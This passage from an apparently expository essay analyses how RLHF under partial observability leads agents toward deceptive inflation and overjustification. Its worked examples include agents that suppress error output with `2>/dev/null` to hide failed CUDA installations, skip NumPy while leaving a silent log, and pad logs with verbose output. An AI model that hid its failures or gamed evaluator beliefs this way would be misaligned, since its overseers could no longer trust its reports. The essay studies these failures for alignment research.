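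If the evaluator is very suspicious, with h = 0.9 and r still equal to 1, they value the silent log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, which is below the −4 they give to a visible failure. An agent that correctly stops therefore looks worse than one that tried to install CUDA and failed. Open installation has J = J_obs = 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Hiding errors has J = −3.4 and J_obs = −2.86. Training on the observed return selects open installation, although it is 3.5 worse than stopping.

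This is overjustification, because underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. The agent attempts an installation that will fail nine times out of ten because a visible failure at least shows the evaluator that the agent isn't hiding one. The evaluator judges every outcome of the chosen policy correctly, so there is no deceptive inflation.

Making the evaluator less suspicious may not be enough. The next table shows the observed returns for the same task at several levels of suspicion.

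| Suspicion, h | Stop after the driver | Install openly | Hide errors | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 2 | Hide errors |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1.46 | Hide errors |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 | Hide errors |
| 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.86 | Install openly |
| 1 | −5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | Install openly |
| *True return* | *1* | *−2.5* | *−3.4* | |

Training never selects stopping. Hiding errors always looks better, because with probability p it leads to a visible success and otherwise it leaves exactly the same log as stopping does. The difference in observed return is

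J_obs(hide) − J_obs(stop) = p × [11 − (1 − h(5 + r))] = p × [10 + h(5 + r)],

which is positive whenever p is above zero. So if success is possible but less likely than 1/3, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose the best policy. Below the switching point of 5/(5 + r) the agent makes the attempt and hides the failures, and above it the agent makes the attempt openly.

This is a stronger result than the first case, where enough suspicion would have led to the right policy. Even at h = 0, where the evaluator correctly values stopping at 1, they overvalue hidden failures so much that an attempt looks better. The errors also reduce the true return by more. With a trusting evaluator it falls by 4.4, of which 3.5 comes from attempting an installation that wasn't worth attempting and 0.9 from the penalty for concealment. In this example, being too suspicious is better than being too trusting, but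 only by 0.9.

Improving the log would help more than improving the evaluator's guess about what happened. Suppose the installation software wrote a line whenever the agent ended the job without attempting CUDA. If the log then contained nothing about CUDA, the evaluator would know that the agent had hidden a failure. The evaluator would value every course of events correctly, and training would select an agent that stops before attempting CUDA. The agent would have to be unable to alter the installation software, since otherwise it could write the line itself to hide a failure.

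The appendix's table of policy values is a safer starting point for checking the derivation than the text around it, where several inequalities name the wrong policy. The thresholds those inequalities lead to are still correct.

### When success leaves no message

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so no output can mean that the installation succeeded. With the `--verbose` flag, it also prints a long record of a successful installation. This record reduces the reward by r because the evaluator would rather not read it.

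Lang and colleagues' formulas imply that installing NumPy is worth 5 and that a failed attempt reduces the reward by 1. Python adds the same amount to all three options, so the figures below omit it. Let d be the evaluator's trust, the probability they assign to a silent NumPy installation when the log confirms only Python. They assign the remaining 1 − d to the agent having skipped NumPy, so they value the silent log at 5d.

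With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the default installation is the best option.

| Option | True return | Observed return, d = 0.1 | Observed return, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with default settings | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with `--verbose` | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator has little trust, training selects the verbose installation. This is overjustification, because underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0 while the true return falls by 0.5. Without the extra output, the evaluator would not believe that the agent had done the work, so the agent fills the log with text that nobody wants to read.

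If the evaluator has a lot of trust, training selects skipping NumPy altogether. The agent gets the credit for a silent success without running the risk of a visible failure. The switch happens where skipping and verbose installation look equally good, at 5d = 1.5, or d = 0.3. For other values of p and r, the switching point is

d = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

Training never selects the default installation, whatever the evaluator's level of trust. A default installation leaves a silent log if it succeeds and an error if it fails, while skipping NumPy always leaves a silent log, so an evaluator who values a silent log more than an error will value skipping more. Adjusting the evaluator's trust can change which mistake the agent makes, but it can't lead to the best policy.

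The case with d = 0.9 is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5 and the observed return rises from 1.75 to 4.5, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation. With the default installation, the evaluator would have valued a real success at 4.5 instead of 5, an average underestimation of 0.25. An agent that skips NumPy does nothing the evaluator could underrate, so underestimation falls to 0. Because the true return also falls, from 2 to 0, the case meets the definition of overjustification.

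The second label, overjustification, doesn't fit this behaviour well. Emmons explained it to Filan as giving up true reward in order to reduce the human's underestimation, and an agent that skips its task hasn't given up anything to inform anyone. But the formal definition requires only that underestimation and true return both fall, not that one causes the other. Lang and colleagues mark both failures for this case in their results table, but call it only deceptive inflation in their appendix discussion. The discussion describes the case better, since overestimation rises by 4.5 and underestimation falls by only 0.25. Anyone who measures these errors in a real system should report their sizes as well as which definitions apply.

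### Checking the theory in simulation

The calculations so far assume that training finds the policy with the highest observed return. Lang and colleagues tested this assumption by running standard RLHF on both examples with a synthetic evaluator, a program that computes choice probabilities from the belief and the Boltzmann rule. They also ran versions in which the learner knew the evaluator's belief.

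Example A has eight courses of events, which make 28 pairs. For each pair, the learner received the exact probability that the evaluator would prefer one to the other. The reward model was a list with one number for each state, and the learner fitted these numbers to the evaluator's choices by logistic regression, using 113,400 updates. The program then found the best policy for the fitted rewards by value iteration, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

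They ran this procedure ten times for each of the four cases above, two from each example, and every run produced the policy that the theory predicts. They then held p at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief. In Example A, the simulated agent switched from hiding errors to open installation exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. In Example B, the simulation matched the theory in all but four settings, where the agent chose the verbose installation instead of skipping NumPy as predicted.

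The simulated reward model had to add up one reward per state, a restriction that the theory leaves out. In Example A this makes no difference, because there are state rewards that add up exactly to the observed returns. Setting the reward of the final, idle state to 0, they are:

| State | True reward | Learned reward, h = 0.5 | Learned reward, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver installed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
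| CUDA installed | 10 | 13 | 15.4 |
| Visible failure | −5 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The agent receives no penalty for a hidden failure, because the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped. At h = 0.9, the agent even receives a small positive reward for a visible failure, because the evaluator then no longer suspects it of hiding one. The learned reward for a visible failure turns positive at exactly h = 5/(5 + r), so the agent's behaviour switches there.

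In Example B, no list of state rewards gives the right totals. If d = 0.4, a log that confirms Python and then shows nothing more looks worth 2 more than Python alone. A visible NumPy failure after Python lowers the observed return from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. If the agent never installed Python, the evaluator knows that an empty log means it did nothing, so a visible failure lowers the observed return from 0 to −1, a drop of 1. A single reward for the failure state can't produce both drops, so the fit is a compromise that makes a failure after Python look less bad than it should and stopping after Python look less good. Both errors favour the verbose installation, which the agent wrongly chose in all four exceptional settings. Lang and colleagues don't discuss these exceptions, but this is probably the cause.

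The agreement is good evidence that the algebra is right and that a simple reward model can learn the observed return closely enough to reproduce both failures. It is not evidence about people, because the synthetic evaluator follows the formula that the theory assumes. It also does not test what happens in ordinary training. The learner saw every possible pair, with exact probabilities instead of noisy answers, and value iteration computed the best policy, so the agent did not have to discover `2>/dev/null` by trial and error. The ten identical runs add little, since only the order of the data and perhaps the starting values could have differed. Lang describes the work as "fully theoretical" in his post about the paper, and the paper contains no experiments, according to the checklist at its end.

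The simulation shows that an agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing the evaluator or what they believe. The trained system consists of only seven numbers and a planning calculation. It hides errors because the learned reward is 0 for a hidden failure and −2 for a visible one.

It is harder to say whether real evaluators behave like the synthetic one. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't compute expected returns and that, in complex environments, they form beliefs about a few features of what happened rather than about the whole sequence of events. In these examples, a careful person could list every event that might explain a silent log and give each one a probability. Nobody could do that for a log of several thousand lines, and the evaluator's suspicion would no longer be a single number to compare with 5/(5 + r).

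## Why a simulator with a fully informed evaluator cannot show these errors

Every failure in the installation examples began with a silent log that could mean two different things. If the evaluator could always tell what had happened, neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification could occur, however long the agent trained. Experimenters can easily give an evaluator the whole state of a simulator, but if they do, they will find neither failure in any agent.

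### The derivation

The observed return is an average of true returns, weighted by the evaluator's belief. Suppose that different courses of events always look different and that the evaluator reads them correctly. When s happens, the evaluator gives it probability 1, so the average contains only G(s), and G_obs(s) = G(s). E+ and E− are therefore zero for every course of events, and their averages are zero under every policy.

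With a fully informed evaluator, E+ and E− are both zero under every policy. Deceptive inflation requires a higher average E+ than under the reference policy, and overjustification requires a lower average E−. Neither can occur, regardless of how far training got or which reference policy the experimenter chose. Lang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as this special case of their model, in which the observation and the belief both match exactly what happened.

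In the CUDA example, the evaluator would have a full view if the log also recorded the commands the agent typed. The added `2>/dev/null` would then reveal every hidden failure, and the evaluator's suspicion h would no longer matter. Open installation would score 3.5, higher than the 3 for hiding errors. With the old graphics card, stopping after the driver would score highest, which cannot happen under the limited view at any level of suspicion.

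Full information is a slightly stronger condition than necessary. The errors disappear as long as events that look the same to the evaluator have the same true return, like the two ways of installing CUDA successfully, and the evaluator rules out every event that doesn't fit the observation.

The condition applies to whole sequences of events, so individual states may still look alike. In the earlier example with a hidden bad start, the evaluator couldn't tell state a from state b, but two ambiguous states in a row had to be a followed by b. A simulator with a blind spot therefore still fully informs the evaluator if the events before or after always reveal what happened there.

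Even an evaluator who sees everything can end up with a bad policy, because a reward model fitted to too few comparisons can be wrong about behaviour that nobody compared. But E+ and E− measure only the evaluator's errors. An experimenter can separate the two problems by showing the evaluator what the trained policy does and asking for a new judgement. An evaluator who watched the endless Pong volleys would see that the system wasn't scoring, whereas people who watched the robot hand hover would presumably have approved of it again.

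### Misreading a full view

An evaluator who sees everything may still misread it, and both failures can then return. Lang and Forré describe each course of events by its features, such as whether a proof is correct. Each feature has an actual strength, a strength that the evaluator believes it has, and a value. The evaluator's error is then

the sum over all features of (believed strength − actual strength) × value.

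This formula doesn't require the evaluator to have missed anything. Suppose a correct proof is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. The evaluator reads a short, correct proof in full but can't follow it, gives it a 30% chance of being right, and so values it at 3. A longer version that spells out every step convinces the evaluator completely, but the extra effort lowers its value by 2, so both its true and estimated values are 8. If these are the only options, training selects the longer version. This is overjustification, because underestimation falls from 7 to 0 while the true return falls from 10 to 8.

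If a third proof is wrong but written so confidently that it looks 90% likely to be right, it looks worth 9 and beats the other two, which is deceptive inflation. A simulator that shows the evaluator everything can therefore produce both failures if the evaluator is weak enough. Such an experiment tests the evaluator's competence, and showing the evaluator more wouldn't help. An evaluator program that computes the true return from the simulator's variables can't make these mistakes.

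### Knowing the policy

An evaluator with a limited view can also be right on average. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider one who knows the exact policy, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly. For each observation, this evaluator's beliefs match how often the policy produces each event that could have led to it, so they value the observation at the true average for those events. Averaging over all observations gives J_obs = J. The evaluator could also work out the policy's expected return directly, without observing anything.

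The robot from the earlier example grasps the ball in half its attempts and hovers in the other half, and every attempt looks the same. An evaluator who knows this values each attempt at 0.5, which is correct on average. But they overrate every hovering attempt by 0.5 and underrate every grasp by 0.5, so average E+ and average E− are both 0.25. This evaluator could choose correctly between this robot and another one, but they couldn't tell which of its attempts to reward.

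If the evaluator knows the policy, training creates no incentive for the two failures, but their definitions can still apply. If the half-successful robot is the best one available, a robot that visibly does nothing has a lower true return by comparison and no underestimation. The idle robot therefore meets the definition of overjustification, even though training on J_obs does not favor it.

Lang and colleagues call this kind of evaluator unrealistic, but an experimenter could create one by accident. This would happen if they programmed an evaluator with a limited view and, after each round of training, recalculated its beliefs from the current policy's own episodes. With enough episodes, each update would close the gap between J_obs and J for that policy, and the experiment would understate the errors a limited view can cause. To avoid this, the experimenter should fix the evaluator's beliefs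 in advance or take them from real people.

### Writing the evaluator's error into the reward

A serious objection is that an experimenter could get the same trained policy without any evaluator. Training uses only the numbers that the simulator supplies, and G_obs is a function of what happened, so the experimenter could calculate G_obs and write it into the simulator as a proxy reward. This would work in the CUDA example. An agent trained on the rewards that RLHF learned at h = 0.5 would hide its errors whether those numbers came from human feedback or from a programmer.

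The objection is right about training, but the formula must meet two conditions. It must give the same score to all courses of events that look the same to the evaluator, and that score must be an average of their true returns, weighted by some belief about which of them happened. The score can therefore be any number from the lowest of those returns to the highest. If a course of events looks like no other, its score must equal its true return.

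In the CUDA example with r = 1, a log that confirms only the driver could come from a job worth 1 or one worth −5. Its score must be between those two numbers and must be the same whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The log of a visible failure must score exactly −4, apart from any constant added to every score. A formula that meets these conditions specifies an observation function and a belief, even if those terms never appear. A simulator that uses the formula therefore contains an evaluator with a limited view, so it isn't a counterexample.

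The belief also determines how the scores should change when the experimenter changes the task. If the penalty for hiding a failure rises by 1, the score of every driver-only log must fall by h. If the log gains a line that reveals hidden failures, the score for stopping must return to 1. A formula with fixed numbers makes neither adjustment, so experimenters can't use it to test whether a better log would help.

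Most wrong formulas don't meet these conditions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a terminal goal pays a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a common state. Another state, the instrumental goal, matters only as a means to the terminal one. The proxy is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it pays M/20. By staying there, the agent earns M/20 on average. When M is large enough, this is more than it would earn by pursuing the terminal goal. The paper proves that this slight error leads to severe misalignment.

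A limited view could cause this error only if the instrumental goal looked the same as something more valuable and both received the same score. The terminal goal is the obvious candidate, but the proxy gives it a different reward, M. The error comes from the wrong reward for one state, and correcting that reward solves the problem. An evaluator who could tell the two goals apart would notice that the agent never moves on to the terminal goal. An experiment with this kind of reward formula can show how much harm a small mistake does, but it doesn't test what happens when an evaluator cannot tell two outcomes apart.

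### When no scores would work

When the evaluator sees only part of what happened, there may be no number to correct. In Example D.4 of the appendix by Lang and colleagues, training fails no matter how the evaluator chooses. States b and c look the same to the evaluator, and action c sometimes leads to state a instead of state c. The paper doesn't give specific values, so suppose that states a and b are worth 0, state c is worth 1, and action c leads to state a 10% of the time.

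Whatever preferences the evaluator gives, training can assign only one score, x, to the image of state a and one score, y, to the image that states b and c share.

| Action | True return | Return under the learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | x |
| b | 0 | y |
| c | 0.9 | 0.9y + 0.1x |

Action c is the best, but its learned return is a weighted average of x and y, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. At best, x and y are equal and all three actions tie, so training can pick c only by luck.

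The argument requires only that, for any two images, the probabilities of preferring each one add up to 1. It therefore applies to careless or prejudiced evaluators, and even to one who knows exactly how training works and chooses their answers to steer it.

Suppose the evaluator is certain that the shared image shows state c, which is correct if the agent takes action c. Action c has an observed return of 0.9 because it sometimes slips, while action b always produces the shared image and has an observed return of 1. Training therefore selects b, whose true return is 0. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 1 and the observed return rises by 0.1, so this is deceptive inflation. Training also selects b if the evaluator thinks state c is only 50% likely, because the observed returns are then 0.45 for c and 0.5 for b.

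An evaluator who knew the policy would correctly rate action c at 0.9 and action b at 0. But they would have to value the same image at 1 when one agent produced it and at 0 when another did, which a reward that depends only on the image can't do. The evaluator's judgement was sound, but they lacked the information to tell b from c. If they had it, they could score states a and b at 0 and state c at 1, and training would select the best action.

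### Proxies that leave something out

Some simple hand-written formulas meet the conditions for an observed return. For example, the household robot's proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom or the kitchen. An evaluator who sees only the attic and assumes the other rooms are still dirty would give the same scores.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses proxies of this kind in general. In its model, true utility depends on several attributes of the world, and the proxy rises with some of them but leaves out the rest. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the agent could still move resources from an omitted attribute to one the proxy includes. Under further conditions, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimisation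 is certain to push true utility below a given level.

Lang and colleagues list this among related work, because a proxy based on limited information may omit things that people care about. In both cases the score is the same for states that differ only in something it doesn't reflect, so the agent can sacrifice that thing without lowering its score. But a proxy that omits an attribute includes no belief about its value, and we need such a belief to tell which of the two failures has occurred. We can see this in the robot's task by comparing an evaluator who assumes that the unseen rooms are dirty with one who assumes that they are clean.

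| Policy | True return | Observed return, rooms assumed dirty | Observed return, rooms assumed clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant of 2, so training on either one selects the attic policy. The first evaluator rates the attic policy correctly but underrates the better policy by 2, so this choice is an example of overjustification. The second evaluator rates the better policy correctly but overrates the attic policy by 2, so the same choice is an example of deceptive inflation.

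Comparisons show only the differences between observed returns, so an experimenter who wants to report E+ and E− also needs to know the value the evaluator assigns to at least one outcome.

A proxy that omits an attribute also can't reward evidence about that attribute. In the CUDA example, silence made the evaluator suspect a hidden failure, so an agent could gain by making its failures visible. An agent whose proxy ignores hidden failures has no such incentive. Experiments with omitted attributes can therefore show an agent neglecting what the evaluator can't see, but not giving up real value to prove what it did.

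A reward can also omit something the evaluator can see, because the designer forgot to include it. The designer can then add it to the formula. If the evaluator can't see it, someone has to install a sensor or improve the log before the designer can add it.

### A test for any testbed

For an evaluator who reads observations correctly, two questions determine whether a reward testbed can show these errors:

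1. Do two courses of events with different true returns look the same to the evaluator?
2. Can the policy choose between them, or at least change how often one of them happens?

If the answer to the first question is no, both errors are zero everywhere. If the first answer is yes but the second is no for every such pair, the evaluator makes the same mistakes equally often under every policy. The average errors then stay constant, so neither definition can apply.

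The second question has to include changes in frequency, as the example with the hidden bad start shows. The agent in that example could only choose whether a start in *a* would look like a start in *b*, but that was enough to produce both failures.

Two positive answers don't guarantee that either failure will appear. In the first CUDA case, the agent installs openly if the evaluator is suspicious enough, even though the log is still ambiguous. A negative result from a testbed that passes the test may therefore depend on the evaluator's beliefs or on how training went, whereas in a simulator with a fully informed evaluator it follows from the definitions.

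One can apply the test by comparing what the evaluator receives with the information that determines the true return. If the evaluator receives all of that information, the answer to the first question is no. If some is missing and the evaluator can't infer it from the rest, one can look for two episodes that differ in the missing information and have different true returns, and then for an action that makes one of them more likely. In the CUDA example, the log leaves out the agent's commands, an episode with a silent log may have a true return of 1 or −5, and the agent can decide whether to risk a hidden failure. If the agent had no way to suppress errors and the evaluator knew this, a silent log would always mean that the agent had stopped, and the same testbed could show neither failure.

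## What can be repaired when the evaluator's limits are known

Standard RLHF makes its errors partly because it treats approval of a silent log as approval of whatever really happened. Software given the evaluator's belief, B, could do better. If someone rates the ambiguous clip of the robot hand at 0.9 because they think it probably shows a grasp, the software could credit most of that rating to grasping. Lang and colleagues show that this approach recovers the true return exactly in some tasks but can't in others, even with unlimited comparisons.

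The robot hand shows the difficulty. Count an obvious miss as 0, and suppose the software knows that the evaluator thinks a grasp is 90% likely. The rating of 0.9 then means that

0.9 × (value of a grasp) + 0.1 × (value of hovering) = 0.9.

This equation holds if a grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, but it also holds if a grasp is worth 0 and hovering is worth 9, and the rating gives no reason to prefer the first answer. If the evaluator were certain of the grasp, hovering would drop out of the equation and the rating would carry no information about it. Rating a clip from the side, in which the hand clearly holds the ball, would fix the value of a grasp separately, and the equation would then give the value of hovering.

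### What the feedback leaves open

To state this in general, write B as a table with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to those events after seeing that observation. Multiplying the table by the return function gives B·G, the list of values the evaluator puts on the observations. Two sets of functions then determine what a learner can infer:

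- **ker B**, the kernel of B, contains every change to the return function that leaves all of those values as they were. Such a change makes some courses of events better and others worse, and the two cancel out under the evaluator's belief.
- **im Γ**, the image of Γ, contains every return function that one can build by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along the way. Γ is the rule that does the adding.

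Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. Their theorem says that another return function built from state rewards, G̃, would produce exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + a constant, where G′ belongs to the ambiguity.

The proof uses the differences between the values in B·G, which the choice probabilities determine. G̃ therefore fits the choices if B·G̃ and B·G differ only by a constant. Each row of B sums to 1, so adding a constant to the return function adds the same constant to every observation's value. Subtracting that constant from G̃ − G leaves a difference that changes no observation's value, so it is in ker B. This difference is also in im Γ, because both return functions and the constant come from state rewards.

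Unlike the theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification, this one doesn't require a given state always to look the same, but it does require the software to have an exact model of the evaluator's belief. When the evaluator sees everything and interprets it correctly, any nonzero change alters at least one value, so no ambiguity remains.

### Why one installation example is ambiguous and the other is not

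In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added `2>/dev/null`. Both successes are worth 11. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely when they see that log. Their feedback then determines only the average of the two values, so a learner may conclude that success is worth 12 with error messages suppressed and 10 without suppression.

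With p = 0.5 and r = 1, that learner would value hiding errors at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5 and open installation at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. It would hide errors even though its model of the evaluator is correct and the true returns are 3 for hiding errors and 3.5 for open installation. The gap between the values it assigns to the two successes could be arbitrarily large and still fit every comparison, which is why Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity dangerous.

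They describe only this gap, but the example contains another. At h = 0.5, the evaluator values the driver-only log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Values of 0 and −4 would give the same average, and some state rewards make the corresponding change to the entirely empty log as well. A learner with those rewards would rate a hidden failure as no worse than a visible one.

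This second gap depends on the example's simplifying assumption that the evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs. If the evaluator were more suspicious of one log than the other, no change to the state rewards could leave both values the same, and the learner could work out what stopping and hidden failure are each worth. An evaluator who misjudges logs to different degrees can therefore be more informative than one who misjudges them all equally, provided the learner knows about the difference.

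The NumPy example has no ambiguity, as solving it step by step shows. Suppose installing Python is worth v and the evaluator's trust, d, is 0.4. The evaluator can recognise an agent that did nothing, worth 0, and one that tried to install NumPy without Python and failed, worth −1, so a failure subtracts 1. The evaluator can also recognise a NumPy failure after Python, worth v − 1, so the learner can infer v, and hence the value of installing Python and stopping. A silent log after Python looks worth v + 2. Since the evaluator gives a 40% chance to a silent NumPy installation, that installation must add 2/0.4 = 5, which is the true figure.

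The second step assumes that a failure is equally bad with or without Python. If a person minded it more after a successful first step, the sum would give the wrong value for stopping, and so for the silent installation. The result therefore depends on an assumption about what people value as well as on knowledge of what they believe. The same assumption prevented the learner from reproducing the observed return in the standard RLHF runs. It helps here because the true return in this example, unlike the observed return, is a sum of state rewards.

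### Training with the belief built in

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations with a learner that was given the evaluator's belief. For each pair, this learner calculated the return of every course of events from its state rewards, averaged those returns using the belief, and compared the averages with the evaluator's choices. The rest of the procedure was unchanged, and r was again 1. The numbers in brackets are true returns.

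| Case | Standard RLHF | Learner given the belief | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hide errors (3) | Hide errors (3) | Install openly (3.5) |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Install openly (−2.5) | Stop after the driver (1) | Stop after the driver (1) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Skip NumPy (0) | Default installation (2) | Default installation (2) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | Verbose installation (1.5) | Default installation (2) | Default installation (2) |

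The learner found the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory guarantees this for the two NumPy cases. In the second CUDA case the ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

The luck is less surprising than it sounds, because a wrong guess does much less harm when p = 0.1. With p = 0.5, the learner hides errors if it overvalues suppressed success by just over 0.5 and undervalues open success by the same amount. With p = 0.1, success is so rare that an attempt would look better than stopping only if a similar mistake about the value of success exceeded 35, or if the learner undervalued stopping by more than 3.5.

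The learner's default tendencies may explain both results. If the evaluator thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, the state rewards with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the feedback produce a policy that hides errors in the first case and stops in the second. Training that starts from rewards of zero tends to favour small rewards, although the paper doesn't give the starting values. In each case, all ten runs gave the same policy, which also suggests a steady tendency rather than chance. But small rewards have no special connection with what the evaluator wants, so one can't rely on this tendency elsewhere. The paper's appendix includes a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

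Even when the method works, it doesn't correct the evaluator's mistakes. In the second CUDA case, the agent correctly stops, but the evaluator still underrates it by 5.4. Comparing the two training methods by the evaluator's ratings would therefore favor the policy from standard RLHF, rated −2.5, over the best policy, rated −4.4.

### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Nobody knows another person's belief exactly. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a bound for a learner that assumes B + Δ when the real belief is B. The learner chooses the return function G̃ whose predicted values come closest to the evaluator's actual ones. If the ambiguity is zero and the size of Δ is at most ρ, for a sufficiently small ρ, then

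‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q.

The bars measure the size of a function across all courses of events. Q is a polynomial of degree 5 in two quantities that depend on B restricted to im Γ, one of which grows without bound as the task gets closer to being ambiguous. A small enough error in the belief therefore leads to a proportionally small error in the return function, though the constant of proportionality can be large. Lang and colleagues use this result to bound the loss in true return.

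In the NumPy example, an evaluator whose trust is d values the silent log at 5d more than Python alone. A learner that assumes the trust is d′ will infer that NumPy is worth 5d/d′. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the learner prefers the default installation to the verbose one only if that inferred value is above 4, so it chooses wrongly if it overestimates the evaluator's trust by more than 25%.

If the real trust is 0.1, assuming 0.13 is enough to make the learner choose the verbose installation again. If the real trust is 0.9, overestimating it can't cause this mistake, because no probability exceeds 1 and the inferred value is therefore at least 4.5. Underestimating trust doesn't change the choice in either case. Small overestimates therefore matter most when the real trust is low.

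The bound doesn't cover the CUDA example, where the ambiguity isn't zero. A more accurate belief wouldn't help there either, since the learner that hid errors already had the exact belief.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down the table B for an agent that issues thousands of commands, so Lang and Forré replace it with a belief model. The model lists the features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether some code contains a security hole. It specifies how strongly each feature is present in each course of events, how strongly the evaluator believes it is present given each observation, and any restrictions on how the evaluator might value the features. The learner is given this model and tries to infer the values from the evaluator's scores. Lang and Forré call the model complete if the scores then determine the true return. The model is complete whenever the actual feature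 strengths in every course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the believed strengths in various observations.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator believes that none of the four has a hole, the scores carry no information about how bad a hole is, and a return function that rewards security holes fits them perfectly. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices. This makes the model complete, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole.

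Suppose an evaluator gives valid code 4 points and subtracts 10 for a security hole they notice. They give 4 to code whose hole they missed and −6 to otherwise similar code whose hole they saw. The learner attributes the 10-point difference to the hole. It can then correct the first score to −6 if it can detect that code's hole itself and determine that the evaluator missed it. Under these conditions, evaluators don't have to catch every fault, as long as they catch each kind at least once.

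Restricting the rewards a learner considers can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré imagine a simplified robot hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward for pressing a button when it is above it. The evaluator looks from below and can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. A learner that allows any state rewards might reward pressing in one position and penalise it in the mirror image, and the two would cancel out in the feedback. If the learner knows that the evaluator values mirror-image positions equally, it can rule this out, and the ambiguity disappears. The learner can't get this knowledge from the feedback, and the assumption would mislead it if the evaluator did value the positions differently.

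The learner doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model. Lang and Forré define one model as covering another if it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the other can. A learner that uses a complete model covering the evaluator's real one will infer the correct return function without knowing which features the evaluator has in mind.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A model with more features and fewer restrictions can cover more evaluators, but it has at least as much ambiguity as any model it covers. A model flexible enough to fit any evaluator might therefore not determine anything about the reward.

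Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to supply both the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. If a linear translation exists between the foundation model's features and the evaluator's, and it also fits the evaluator's beliefs, the foundation model covers the evaluator's model. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work. The research on sparse autoencoders is some evidence that a large model has features like "security hole". The correction depends on the model also representing which holes a particular evaluator will overlook, and the research is weaker evidence for that.

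Lang and colleagues also mention letting the evaluator ask the trained system about whatever the evaluator couldn't see. This would avoid modeling the evaluator's belief, but it would require finding out what the system believes and translating that into human terms, which Lang and colleagues describe as unsolved.

### When the assistant shares the human's goal

The methods described so far try to extract a better reward from an evaluator's feedback. Another approach is to ask what an assistant would do if it wanted exactly what the human wants. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows how that reward depends on what happens, so the assistant has to learn it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the human and the assistant may each see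 things the other can't.

One of their examples reverses the CUDA story. An assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then do nothing, which yields 0, or run an experiment, which yields 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the log shows that the installation worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. In RLHF, the human only judges, and the agent gains by influencing the judgement. In this example, the human acts on what they know, and a false belief would lower the assistant's reward as much as the human's.

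Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant can avoid hiding anything without any loss when it has no private information and the human responds optimally. Otherwise, hiding things can be useful.

An action is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would have given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if the human could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse. For example, an assistant interferes if it turns off a log for no other benefit. An assistant that skips a report because it takes two days to write isn't interfering, since writing the report would also have changed the world.

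The definition does not include motives or whether the human ends up worse off. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons an assistant trying to serve the human's interests might interfere.

An assistant can remove information to pass on what it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, some of which don't work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can see which ones do, but it can't send messages and can only remove entries from the list. If it removes the incompatible versions, the human can pick any that remain. When only one of four versions is compatible, this raises the chance that a human choosing at random will succeed from 25% to 100%. An assistant that can communicate freely doesn't have to filter the list, but Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them.

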